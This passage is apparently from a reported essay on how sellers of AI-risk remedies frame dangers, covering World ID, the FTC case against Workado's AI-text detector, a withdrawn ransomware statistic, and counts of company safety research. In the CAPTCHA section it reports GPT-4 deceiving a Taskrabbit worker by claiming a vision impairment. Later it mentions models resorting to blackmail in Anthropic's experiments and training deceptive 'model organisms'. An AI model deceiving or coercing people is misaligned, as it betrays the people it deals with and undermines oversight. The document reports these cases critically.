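These consequences may also change what companies say. A commenter on Newport's post compared AI developers with the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew their products posed grave risks and worked hard to conceal them. Lawyers who read the November complaint have an obvious reason to advise their clients to say less about danger. If companies followed that advice, outsiders would lose a source of information that is biased but sometimes correct, including early accounts of models the public has not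 yet seen.

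## Remedies that can be tested: proof of humanity, AI-text detectors and ransomware statistics

Some companies sell protection against AI dangers smaller than catastrophe, such as bots that pose as people, essays written by chatbots and criminals who use AI to break into computers. Outsiders can often measure how well these remedies work, or at least check the statistics used to advertise them. Nobody can yet test whether a safety-minded company makes an AI catastrophe less likely. But the companies selling these smaller remedies have the same reason to exaggerate as those that warn of extinction, so their cases show how such claims hold up when checked.

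### An eye scan to prove that someone is human

In 2019 Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, an identity project originally called Worldcoin. Alex Blania, also one of Altman's co-founders at Merge Labs, runs the company. According to TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now*, Altman expected AI to become so human-like that people could no longer tell whether anything online came from a real person. World made a stronger claim in 2026, quoted by Biometric Update, that AI agents create "an existential challenge for the integrity of digital interaction."

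World's remedy is the Orb, a white sphere about the size of a beach ball with a camera inside. TIME describes what happens when someone looks into it:

1. Software uses an infrared camera, a thermometer and other sensors to check that it is facing a living person.
2. A telephoto lens photographs the iris, whose fine furrows differ from person to person.
3. The Orb converts the picture into an iris code, a string of 12,800 ones and zeros.
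4. The system compares this code, in encrypted form, with the codes of everyone already enrolled.
5. The Orb turns the code into several derivative codes, encrypts them, sends them to separate servers and deletes its own copy of the data.

A new user gets a World ID on her phone and some of the project's cryptocurrency, worth about $42 in spring 2025. When she uses the ID on a website, the site receives only confirmation that she is human.

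Many companies already use passkeys, which prove that someone controls a particular device, but one person can control a thousand devices. *How to save the internet* (Birchall, 2026) explains that World offers proof that an account belongs to one unique human. This makes step 4 the most important part of the product.

That step gets harder as more people enroll. If the system confused two different people once in a billion comparisons (a hypothetical rate), it would wrongly match about 1.8 percent of honest newcomers to someone else when 18 million people had enrolled, and nearly all of them when 8 billion had. Keeping such mistakes below 1 percent with 8 billion enrolled would require fewer than one error in 800 billion comparisons. Tools for Humanity wants to verify everyone on Earth, so good results with today's users would not prove that the system works at that scale.

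### What World ID stops

World ID is most useful against someone who wants many accounts. A spammer can use a program to open 10,000 accounts overnight on a forum that asks only for an email address, but would need the help of 10,000 people if the forum required a World ID from the Orb.

He might still be able to rent or buy other people's identities. A verified person could lend him her phone, or log in and let his program take over. World's $42 sign-up bonus roughly indicates what some people would accept for an eye scan. A student who had just visited an Orb in Seoul told TIME, "I just came for the money." At that price, 10,000 identities would cost $420,000, which is far too much for most spam. But a ticket scalper who makes $300 on each resale could pay $42 for an identity and keep $258. World ID is therefore likely to work better against spam than against scalping, which Tools for Humanity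 also promises to reduce.

Birchall reports that the musician Anderson .Paak used Concert Kit, the company's ticketing product, to reserve 1,000 tickets for verified humans, and that it reportedly blocked more than 100,000 bot attempts. That figure shows that bots tried to buy tickets, but some of the verified buyers could have been working for scalpers. A researcher could check by counting how many of the 1,000 tickets later appeared on resale sites.

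World's Face Auth feature partly defends against lending by comparing a live selfie with the photograph the Orb took of the user, which stays on her phone. A buyer would need the original owner's face whenever a website asked for a selfie, so an identity sold outright would lose much of its value. Face Auth would not stop an owner from taking the selfies herself for a fee.

World ID also doesn't show that a human wrote a particular message. TIME cites University of Zurich researchers who found that AI-written comments on a Reddit forum were up to six times as successful as human ones at changing readers' minds. Someone with a single verified account could paste in many such comments. World's AgentKit lets AI agents act on behalf of verified humans. This can help a website hold one person responsible for each agent, but readers still won't know whether a person or an agent wrote a given comment.

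Proof of humanity addresses the danger more closely on video calls. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a call on which every other participant was a deepfake, a convincing AI imitation of a real person. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes World ID for Zoom, which became generally available to business customers in October 2026. The tool compares a participant's Orb photograph, a live selfie and frames from the call, and shows a "Human" badge if all three match. A thief using a deepfake of the finance director would fail this check, because the deepfake would not match the thief's own Orb photograph.

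One check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. A longer period is more convenient but gives an intruder who takes over the account more time to exploit the badge. The system also works only if people notice when a badge is missing. They probably would at a firm where every colleague has one, but probably not on a call with a new supplier who has never used an Orb.

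People can be "Verified by World" without having the Orb scan their eyes. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that they can also use a selfie or a government ID, and that each company using the system decides which level to require. An outsider testing World ID would have to test each level separately.

### How many people have joined

World had verified about 12 million people by spring 2025 and aimed for 50 million by the end of that year. By April 2026 it had verified about 17.9 million, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. The original plan was to verify a billion people, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Business Insider. World had reached less than 2 percent of that goal when Tools for Humanity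 began laying off staff in June.

Low adoption of World ID limits the protection it offers as well as its business. A forum that admitted only people with a World ID would exclude more than 99 percent of humanity, so most websites can only make the check optional, and bots can skip it.

World may benefit from partnerships. Tinder, DocuSign and Shopify have adopted or plan to adopt parts of its system, and some financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enroll employees. But Torpey points out that two firms helping to develop the Zoom product, Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, have ties to World's cryptocurrency. Bain's crypto arm bought some in 2025, and Pantera led a $52.5 million purchase in July 2026. Their interest in the product is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by a bank with no stake in World would be.

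### What privacy regulators found

Torpey also summarizes decisions by regulators and courts. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered Worldcoin to stop scanning people's faces and irises, calling the collection of these images "unnecessary and excessive." A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin companies to delete the biometric data they had collected there, because they had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. In October 2025, the Philippines' privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order, finding that the project's payments to people amounted to "undue influence."

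These decisions concern how the company collected the data and whether people agreed freely. They do not show that anybody stole or misused an iris code. Tools for Humanity says that the Orb deletes its photographs after sending the data to the user's phone, and it has published much of its code so that outside experts can check its privacy claims.

The dispute over deletion is harder to resolve. TIME's reporter discovered, weeks after his own scan, that users can delete the iris code on their phones but not the derivative codes on the servers, so an Orb would still recognize them if they returned. Tools for Humanity argues that the derivative codes are anonymous and so no longer personal data. German regulators disagreed and ordered the company to let European users delete the derivative codes too. The company appealed.

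Damien Kieran, then the company's chief privacy officer, told TIME that full deletion would destroy the product. Someone banned from a website could delete her data, return to an Orb, get a new ID and claim the free cryptocurrency again. Kieran was right about how the system works, but this means the loss of privacy is part of the remedy. A system that guarantees one identity per person has to keep a record of everyone it has scanned. Better encryption can make that record safer, but the company can't let people delete their entries without weakening the guarantee.

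### Selling the problem and the cure

OpenAI, which Altman also runs, makes some of the tools that create demand for World. OpenAI launched the video app Sora 2 in September 2025, and Torpey recalls that realistic fake videos of Altman quickly filled the app's feed.

Trevor Traina, the chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, denies that this is a conflict of interest, calling it "the absolute opposite" in Benzinga's *Sam Altman Builds AI Trust Problems and Solutions at Once* (2026). He argues that Altman foresaw the problem and helped develop a solution, and that any company can use World's open protocol. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, replied that people will distrust a solution from someone who plays a key role in creating the problem.

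The history gives Traina some support. Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity three years before ChatGPT came out, so he did not invent the danger to exploit OpenAI's success. Other companies' AI also makes convincing fakes, so the problem would remain if OpenAI closed. But an open protocol does not remove the financial interest. Blania told TIME, "I'm really excited to make a lot of money." A quarter of all Worldcoins go to the company's backers and staff, including Altman and Blania, and the company could charge websites that use World ID.

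Altman played down the danger in 2025, telling TIME that he thought more about the good World could do than about avoiding a "bot overrun." As with Merge Labs, his original warning had softened by the time he was selling AI to the public, although the company revived it in its 2026 statements.

### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool called AI Content Detector that judged whether a human or a chatbot had written a text. In its advertisements, the company warned that writing flagged as AI could suffer in search rankings, professors' grades and readers' opinions, and claimed that the detector was 98.3 percent accurate. People could use it free within limits, and from September 2023 to August 2024 they could pay $49 a month for unlimited use.

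Workado also sold a way to avoid detection. Its subscription suggested rewrites of flagged passages, and one advertisement promised to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content." A false alarm could therefore win the company a customer, because someone whose own writing was flagged had a reason to pay for a rewrite. Workado boasted that its detector was so good that it would flag human writing "if it sounds robotic."

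The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, traced the 98.3 percent figure to tests by two Norwegian students. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built, trained or tested the AI model behind its detector. It used a free model that the students had made for an undergraduate thesis and published online, and it relied on their test results for academic text.

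The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, and that it could also recognize text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. Most of its customers wanted to check marketing copy and other ordinary prose. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, where its best overall accuracy was 74.5 percent and it recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts.

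A detector learns whatever clues separate the examples in its training data. ChatGPT might, for example, often begin an abstract with "This study investigates," a phrase it would rarely use in a mattress advertisement. A model that relied on such clues would easily catch AI-written abstracts but miss AI-written mattress advertisements. The students described their scores as "in-domain," meaning that they had tested each model on the kind of text it was trained on. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, by Sivesind and Winje, also lists a model trained on Wikipedia introductions that reached 99.8 percent accuracy on that material. Neither score measures how well a detector works on marketing copy.

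The FTC's press release gave the accuracy on general text as 53 percent, and its consumer protection director said the product "did no better than a coin toss." The comparison fairly describes how well the product caught AI writing but understates its overall accuracy. If the figures of 74.5 percent overall and 53.2 percent on AI writing come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly passed about 96 percent of the human texts, while a coin toss would have flagged half of them. The detector's main fault on general text was that it missed AI writing, though even a low rate of false alarms can hurt many people.

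### How many honest students would it accuse?

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that really is 98 percent accurate on both human and AI essays. The number of honest students the university accuses, and how far it can trust an accusation, depend on how many students cheat.

| Essays written by AI | Honest students accused | AI essays caught | Accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
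| 5,000 (50%) | 100 | 4,900 | 2% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 160 | 1,960 | 8% |
| 500 (5%) | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 100 (1%) | 198 | 98 | 67% |

The detector is equally good in every row. But when cheating is rare, there are so many honest essays that the few wrongly flagged can outnumber the cheats. If 1 percent of the essays come from AI, two out of three accused students are innocent. This is called the base-rate problem because the result depends on how common cheating is.

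An advertised accuracy rate also doesn't show which mistakes a detector makes. On an even mix of human and AI texts, a detector could reach 98 percent by wrongly flagging 4 percent of the human texts and catching all the AI ones, or by missing 4 percent of the AI texts and flagging no human ones. If 5 percent of the university's essays came from AI, the first detector would lead to false accusations against 380 honest students, and the second would lead to none. Sivesind and Winje published enough detail to work this out for the model that Workado used. If their test set was evenly divided, the model wrongly flagged about 3.3 percent of human abstracts, a rate that would mean about 310 false accusations at the same university.

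At the rates the FTC's figures imply for general text, the detector would do worse in both respects, accusing about 400 honest students and catching only 266 of the 500 cheats. Student essays differ from both abstracts and marketing copy, so the true numbers could be better or worse. The university would have to test the detector on its own students' writing to find out.

At a 2 percent error rate, an honest student who submits 40 essays over a degree has about a 55 percent chance of at least one false accusation, if the mistakes are independent. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because a detector would repeatedly flag a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's and never flag others. Running a second essay through the same detector is therefore a poor way to confirm an accusation.

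The FTC proposed a settlement with Workado in April 2025 and approved it 3 to 0 in August. Workado must hold reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) also requires it to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. The company must notify customers and file compliance reports. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* notes that Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing, and that detectors lose accuracy over time unless their makers update them. A good test from 2023 would therefore be weak evidence of how a detector performs on text from 2026 models.

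### The claim that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, gave a false number about the danger, whereas Workado's was about the remedy. The paper said that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk.

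Siegel and colleagues labeled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups as AI-driven, which came to 2,272 out of 2,811, or 80.83 percent. Readers could easily mistake this figure for the share of attacks in which investigators found AI at work. Under this method, if a group had once used a chatbot to correct the English in a ransom note, all its attacks that year would have counted as AI-driven.

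The evidence for the labels was often weak. For Akira, which contributed 314 attacks, the paper cited an article with the words "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, but a prediction isn't evidence about attacks in 2024. The paper had better evidence for FunkSec, which the security company Check Point had described as powered by AI. FunkSec accounted for 74 of the attacks, or 2.6 percent, but that isn't a reliable estimate of AI's share either, because nobody had examined the individual attacks by FunkSec or the other groups.

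The paper also presents 2,811 as the total number of recorded attacks in 2023 and 2024, but in a later table, that is the exact sum of ten prominent groups' attacks in 2024 alone. The same groups carried out another 2,751 in 2023. The 80 percent figure is therefore the share of the ten groups' 2024 attacks that eight of them carried out, and it excludes all smaller groups. The table's title also labels all ten groups "AI associated," which would make the share 100 percent.

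Siegel and colleagues also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks. Both appeared in 2017, years before ChatGPT was released, and neither needed AI to spread between computers. Elsewhere they said older malware had "AI-like features," which could describe almost any automatic program.

After its warning, the paper urged executives to adopt AI-powered defenses, including automated software that estimates a company's cyber risk, and cited a page on Safe Security's own website in support. The title page disclosed that two authors worked for the company, but the MIT name probably made the statistic look more independent than it was. In September 2025, the trade journalist Cam Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the number "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive, real-world data.

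Security researchers who investigate attacks were scathing about MIT Sloan's ransomware paper. Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, said that incident-response firms kept finding that attackers had got in by familiar means, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins mocked the paper's methods. Critics also objected that the paper never explained how its authors had determined that AI played a part in the attacks. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine.

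Beaumont's evidence from incident reports can miss minor uses of AI, because an investigator who finds a stolen password may not be able to tell whether the thief used a chatbot to write the email that obtained it. The reports are much better evidence against the paper's claim that AI automated entire attacks with little human help. In November 2026, Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, basing its warning on attacks it had seen. That rise came later, so it doesn't support the paper's statistic.

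### What outsiders needed

Workado had also called its detector "one of the most trusted in the industry," which a regulator would have struggled to disprove. The 98.3 percent figure was specific enough for the FTC to check. Because the model was public, the students' results on other kinds of text were also available, so the FTC did not have to rely on Workado for data.

The ransomware paper was easy to check for a similar reason. Siegel and colleagues printed a table of attacks by each group, so readers could add up the numbers and find the mistake in the total. Beaumont could compare their conclusion with cases he and other investigators had handled. If Safe Security had published only the percentage, critics would have had to argue about whether it sounded plausible.

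World has given outsiders some of what they need to evaluate World ID. Experts can read its published code, and anyone can compare its number of users with its targets. Outsiders still lack a good measure of how often someone other than the owner controls a verified account. A dating site or ticket seller could estimate this by calling a random sample of verified users for a live check and publishing how many failed. That failure rate would be a better measure of World ID's value than the number of people who have looked into an Orb.

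Checking can still take a long time. Workado advertised its detector's accuracy until June 2024, and the FTC's order became final 14 months later. People were still repeating the ransomware statistic as fact five months after the paper came out, although readers could have found the mistake in the paper's table on the first day.

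## Which dangers get attention and which do not

A seller can distort the picture of a danger while saying only true things, and this is harder to catch than the false number in the ransomware paper, which readers could find by adding up a table. A locksmith asked what threatens a house will probably talk about burglary. Burglars do exist, and his locks stop some of them. But he may not mention faulty wiring, which he can't fix, or the chance that a family will fumble with their new deadbolt during a fire. He may describe an armed gang instead of counting last year's break-ins on the street. He may also warn about the flimsy locks sold across the road.

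A threat model is a specific account of who or what could cause harm, by what route, and to whom. The locksmith has distorted his in four ways:

- choosing dangers that his product answers
- leaving out harm that his product causes
- stressing an extreme outcome that nobody can check
- placing the danger in a rival's product

He doesn't have to lie, or even notice. Someone who works on locks all day thinks about burglars. Companies that sell protection against AI can drift in the same way:

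| Product or company | Danger named | Danger it acts on | Danger left out or played down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's implant | Superintelligent AI leaves people behind | Loss of movement or speech | An AI that manipulates people through the implant |
| Grok | An AI that has learned to lie turns on people | Some false or evasive answers | Abusive images that users ask for |
| Optimus | A hostile AI or the wrong person commands the robots | Some collisions, if the robot stays slow and weak | Falls, and injuries from tools |
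| Claude Mythos Preview | Attackers use AI to find unknown flaws | Unknown flaws in widely used software | Exposed passwords and slow updates |
| Anthropic as a company | Careless developers build dangerous AI | Faults in its own models, and perhaps rivals' habits | A faster race, though Amodei admits this |
| World ID | Bots pass for people | One person opening many accounts | Rented identities, and AI text that verified people post |
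| Workado's detector | AI writing hurts grades and search rankings | Research abstracts written by ChatGPT | False accusations against human writers |

The dangers in the last column are mostly more ordinary than those the sellers named. Leaving them out is not wrong in itself, just as a company that makes smoke alarms has no duty to warn about burglars. An omission matters more when the product causes the harm, as Workado's detector did when it flagged human writing as AI-generated, or when buyers assume the warning covers every danger.

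Warnings about rivals can be accurate, since some developers are more careless than others. One check is to apply the warning to the company that gives it. Musk's claim that the profit motive makes AI unsafe, for example, also applied to his own company, xAI. Warnings of extreme outcomes such as human extinction are harder to check because there are no past cases to compare them with. A seller who predicts extinction therefore runs little risk of being proved wrong, though the prediction may still be right.

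### The CAPTCHA story

A frightening story can also lose the details people need to judge it. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a television audience how OpenAI's GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle websites use to keep out bots. In his account, the model went to Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment.

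Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares this account with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human and given it a Taskrabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They dealt with the worker on its behalf and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. GPT-4 did make up the vision impairment, so the story is some evidence that a model will deceive people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that a model would think of hiring and deceiving someone without help.

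Harari's version closely follows the one in OpenAI's system card, which leaves out the prompts and the human help. Quanta Magazine suspects that companies tell such stories because fear is good advertising. That may be one reason, but someone could also have dropped the same details just by shortening a long transcript to a paragraph. In April 2026, the magazine corrected its own description of how people guided the model.

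### What the companies study

A company's published research is another sign of which dangers it takes seriously. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers by research area, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted only technical work on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They also judged whether research in each area would help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators or the usefulness of its products.

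| Research area | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | More helpful chatbots that offend fewer people |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Appeals to technical recruits, and may lead to better models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Sales for higher-stakes uses |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | Evidence to show regulators and the public |
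| Power-seeking | 3 | Limits on it could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products, though some methods are still theoretical |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's kind of AI) | 2 | Little soon |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Help with privacy law |
| Model organisms (small models made to misbehave for study) | 1 | May alarm the public and invite regulation |
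| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Useful for AI agents, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control of AI that may have bad aims | 0 | Not among the areas they expected companies to keep neglecting |

The two most crowded areas account for 50 of the 80 papers. Work on human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, began as safety research and turned out to make chatbots much easier to sell. Work on model organisms is at the other extreme. In this kind of experiment, a company might train a small model to deceive people and find that ordinary safety training doesn't stop the deception. A company has some reason to avoid such experiments. The finding would give lawmakers a reason to regulate, and if a product later deceived someone, a court might find the company negligent because it knew about the problem.

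Incentives don't fully explain why interpretability research came second, since few customers notice it. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may be the reason. Their count also misses unpublished work, which is probably common in robustness because describing a defense can help attackers defeat it. Even categories with no papers counted may have had some research. DeepMind had a team working on interactions among AI systems, but its relevant papers fell outside the search. Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, safety among several systems and safety by design to progress slowly unless governments, universities or donors paid for it.

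*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) defines safety research to include what happens once people start using a product. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, and classifies 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. They gave less attention to bias over time, and academics now do nearly all of the research on it.

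Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, misinformation and addictive design. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' matched. Universities don't sell chatbots, so the profit motive can't explain most of the shortage of such research. Academics may lack data, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. Overall, 16 percent of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of the universities'.

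The topics differ more than the totals do. Dividing the counts by each group's output gives these rates:

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as academics did, and about misinformation a third as often. A customer who gets an invented fact may cancel her subscription, while the harm from a spam campaign falls mostly on people who never bought anything. This contrast fits the incentive explanation better than the overall figures of 4 and 6 percent do, but it rests on small numbers, including only eight company papers on misinformation. A keyword also doesn't show that a paper is about risk. Only 18 percent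 of the finance papers counted as safety research, and many of the others may describe ways to use AI in a bank.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) examines how much attention AI developers and researchers give to two harms that a popular assistant could cause through ordinary use, addiction and deskilling (the loss of skills that people stop practicing). The technical documents that seven American and Chinese developers published from 2022 to 2025 regularly discussed discrimination, harmful content and criminal misuse, but hardly mentioned addiction or deskilling. At leading AI conferences in 2025, about 10 of 18,000 papers dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

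Some evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken people's skills. In one study, doctors who had grown used to AI assistance during colonoscopies did worse without it. In another, with almost 1,000 consultants, AI helped people complete data science tasks but left them less able to answer technical questions about the work. A company whose assistant made users think first, or told them to log off, would protect them better but might lose business.

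Chalkidis and Søgaard also offer more innocent explanations. Software can spot a slur in a single answer, but the decline of a skill takes months to show and can't be seen in any one conversation. Companies have to deal with hate speech and discrimination because laws cover them. The two researchers acknowledge that their list of causes depends heavily on their own perception. A keyword search can also miss work that uses other words. Which dangers get attention is also changing. In April 2026, xAI's system card for Grok 4.20 reported how often the model supported users' delusions.

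### What drug research can and cannot tell us

Medicine has much better measurements of how a sponsor's interests affect research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, pooled papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 50 of 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

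Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks for bias. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the real treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often.

Sismondo (2021) explains how this can happen in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Drug companies usually pay for a trial and also design it, analyze it and draft the article, either themselves or through contractors. Even if every number in the article is correct, the company might have tested its new pill against a weak dose of an old one, stopped the trial before a side effect had time to appear, or published only its successful trials.

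More recent figures show a similar pattern. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 percent of trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of trials that combined industry money with other funding.

For AI companies, the choice of topic matters as much as the result, so nutrition research is a closer parallel. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects that the food industry sponsored. Forty percent of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10 percent looked at highly processed food. Lack of exercise is bad for people, but a reader who saw only this research would get a wrong idea of what to worry about.

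The comparison with drugs is limited by several differences between the industries. A drug company nearly always wants a trial to show that its drug works, so researchers can tell which results favor the sponsor. An AI company may gain both from showing that its model is safe and from showing that it is powerful enough to be dangerous. Drug researchers can compare hundreds of sponsored trials with independent trials of similar treatments, but few outsiders can repeat an experiment on an AI company's unreleased model. Drug regulators also receive unpublished trial results, which researchers used to discover that companies were much more likely to publish favorable trials of antidepressants. People who study AI companies have no such archive.

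Even in medicine, sponsorship doesn't always bias results in the same direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that company-funded animal experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs reported smaller benefits, although they still tended to draw more favorable conclusions. A plausible reason is that a company wants to discover that a drug is useless before it pays for trials in people. An AI company similarly has good reason to find its model's faults before customers do. The drug figures therefore make it reasonable to suspect sponsored AI research, but they don't show how far to discount it.

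### Findings that hurt sales

AI companies do publish unwelcome results. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a study that followed nearly 1,000 people using ChatGPT for four weeks. Chalkidis and Søgaard recount that people who used it more were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more emotionally. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the loneliness. The result was still awkward for a company that benefits when people use its product often.

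xAI published a high rate of lying for one of its own models. Anthropic published experiments in which leading models resorted to blackmail, and Strauss and colleagues note that it has also described how criminals used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake accounts.

Some of these disclosures hurt a company more than others. A report about criminals presents the company as the one that caught them. A blackmailing model is alarming, but it also sounds clever. The loneliness study is better evidence of candor because it concerned ordinary customers using the product as intended, and it neither advertised a new ability nor came with a remedy for sale. Publications like these show that companies disclose some findings that could hurt them, but not how many others stayed private. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that companies published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023,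 with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics such as Marx object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this objection into two claims, that talk of extinction has effects such as more hype and investment, and that those effects distract people from present harms. Both claims are open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract investors, more money for AI wouldn't necessarily make anyone care less about biased hiring software.

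Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on individuals in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, most were in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

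One group of participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

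As intended, the extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But they didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI's ability to cause present harms 0.18 points higher. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

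This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, that people who start to fear extinction stop caring about fake videos and lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about legislators. A survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a committee with time for ten hearings has to drop one whenever it adds another. Research budgets are limited in the same way. Five short news items also can't reproduce years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

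*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is an openly argumentative study of how AI safety research treats racism against Black people. It points out that most developers' safety frameworks set triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework sends cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination to an independent ethics committee. The omission from the other frameworks doesn't prove neglect, because Chalkidis and Søgaard found that developers' technical documents had covered discrimination from the start.

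Silva and Oduro also used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics research. The total number of papers nearly tripled in that time, so safety could overtake ethics without ethics researchers publishing any less. Safety research may still have attracted money or talent that would otherwise have gone to ethics, but counting papers can't measure that.

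Only 11 percent of the safety papers in the study mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the definitions. The classifier had to give each paper a single main label, and its instructions put discrimination and loss of privacy under ethics and catastrophic risk under safety. A paper mainly about racist hiring software could therefore hardly count as safety research. But the definitions don't explain why only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race at all.

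### What counts as safety

Chalkidis and Søgaard classified about 12 percent of papers in 2025 as safety research, nearly twice the share that Silva and Oduro found. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched a somewhat different set of conferences and also counted work on hate speech, fairness and factual errors as safety. Whether "AI safety" neglects present harms depends partly on how broadly the term is defined.

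In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how the word spread. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated aggression among children. It came to include a new kind of case, behavior among adults at work (horizontal creep), and milder cases, single or unintentional acts (vertical creep).

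Engineers have traditionally called a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli argue that in AI the word has expanded horizontally to cover other kinds of harm, such as social injustice and human extinction, and vertically to cover milder effects on wellbeing, such as low mood. Which harms look like additions depends on the starting point. Extinction was the central concern for the people who debated superintelligence before chatbots existed, so to them bias would look like the later addition.

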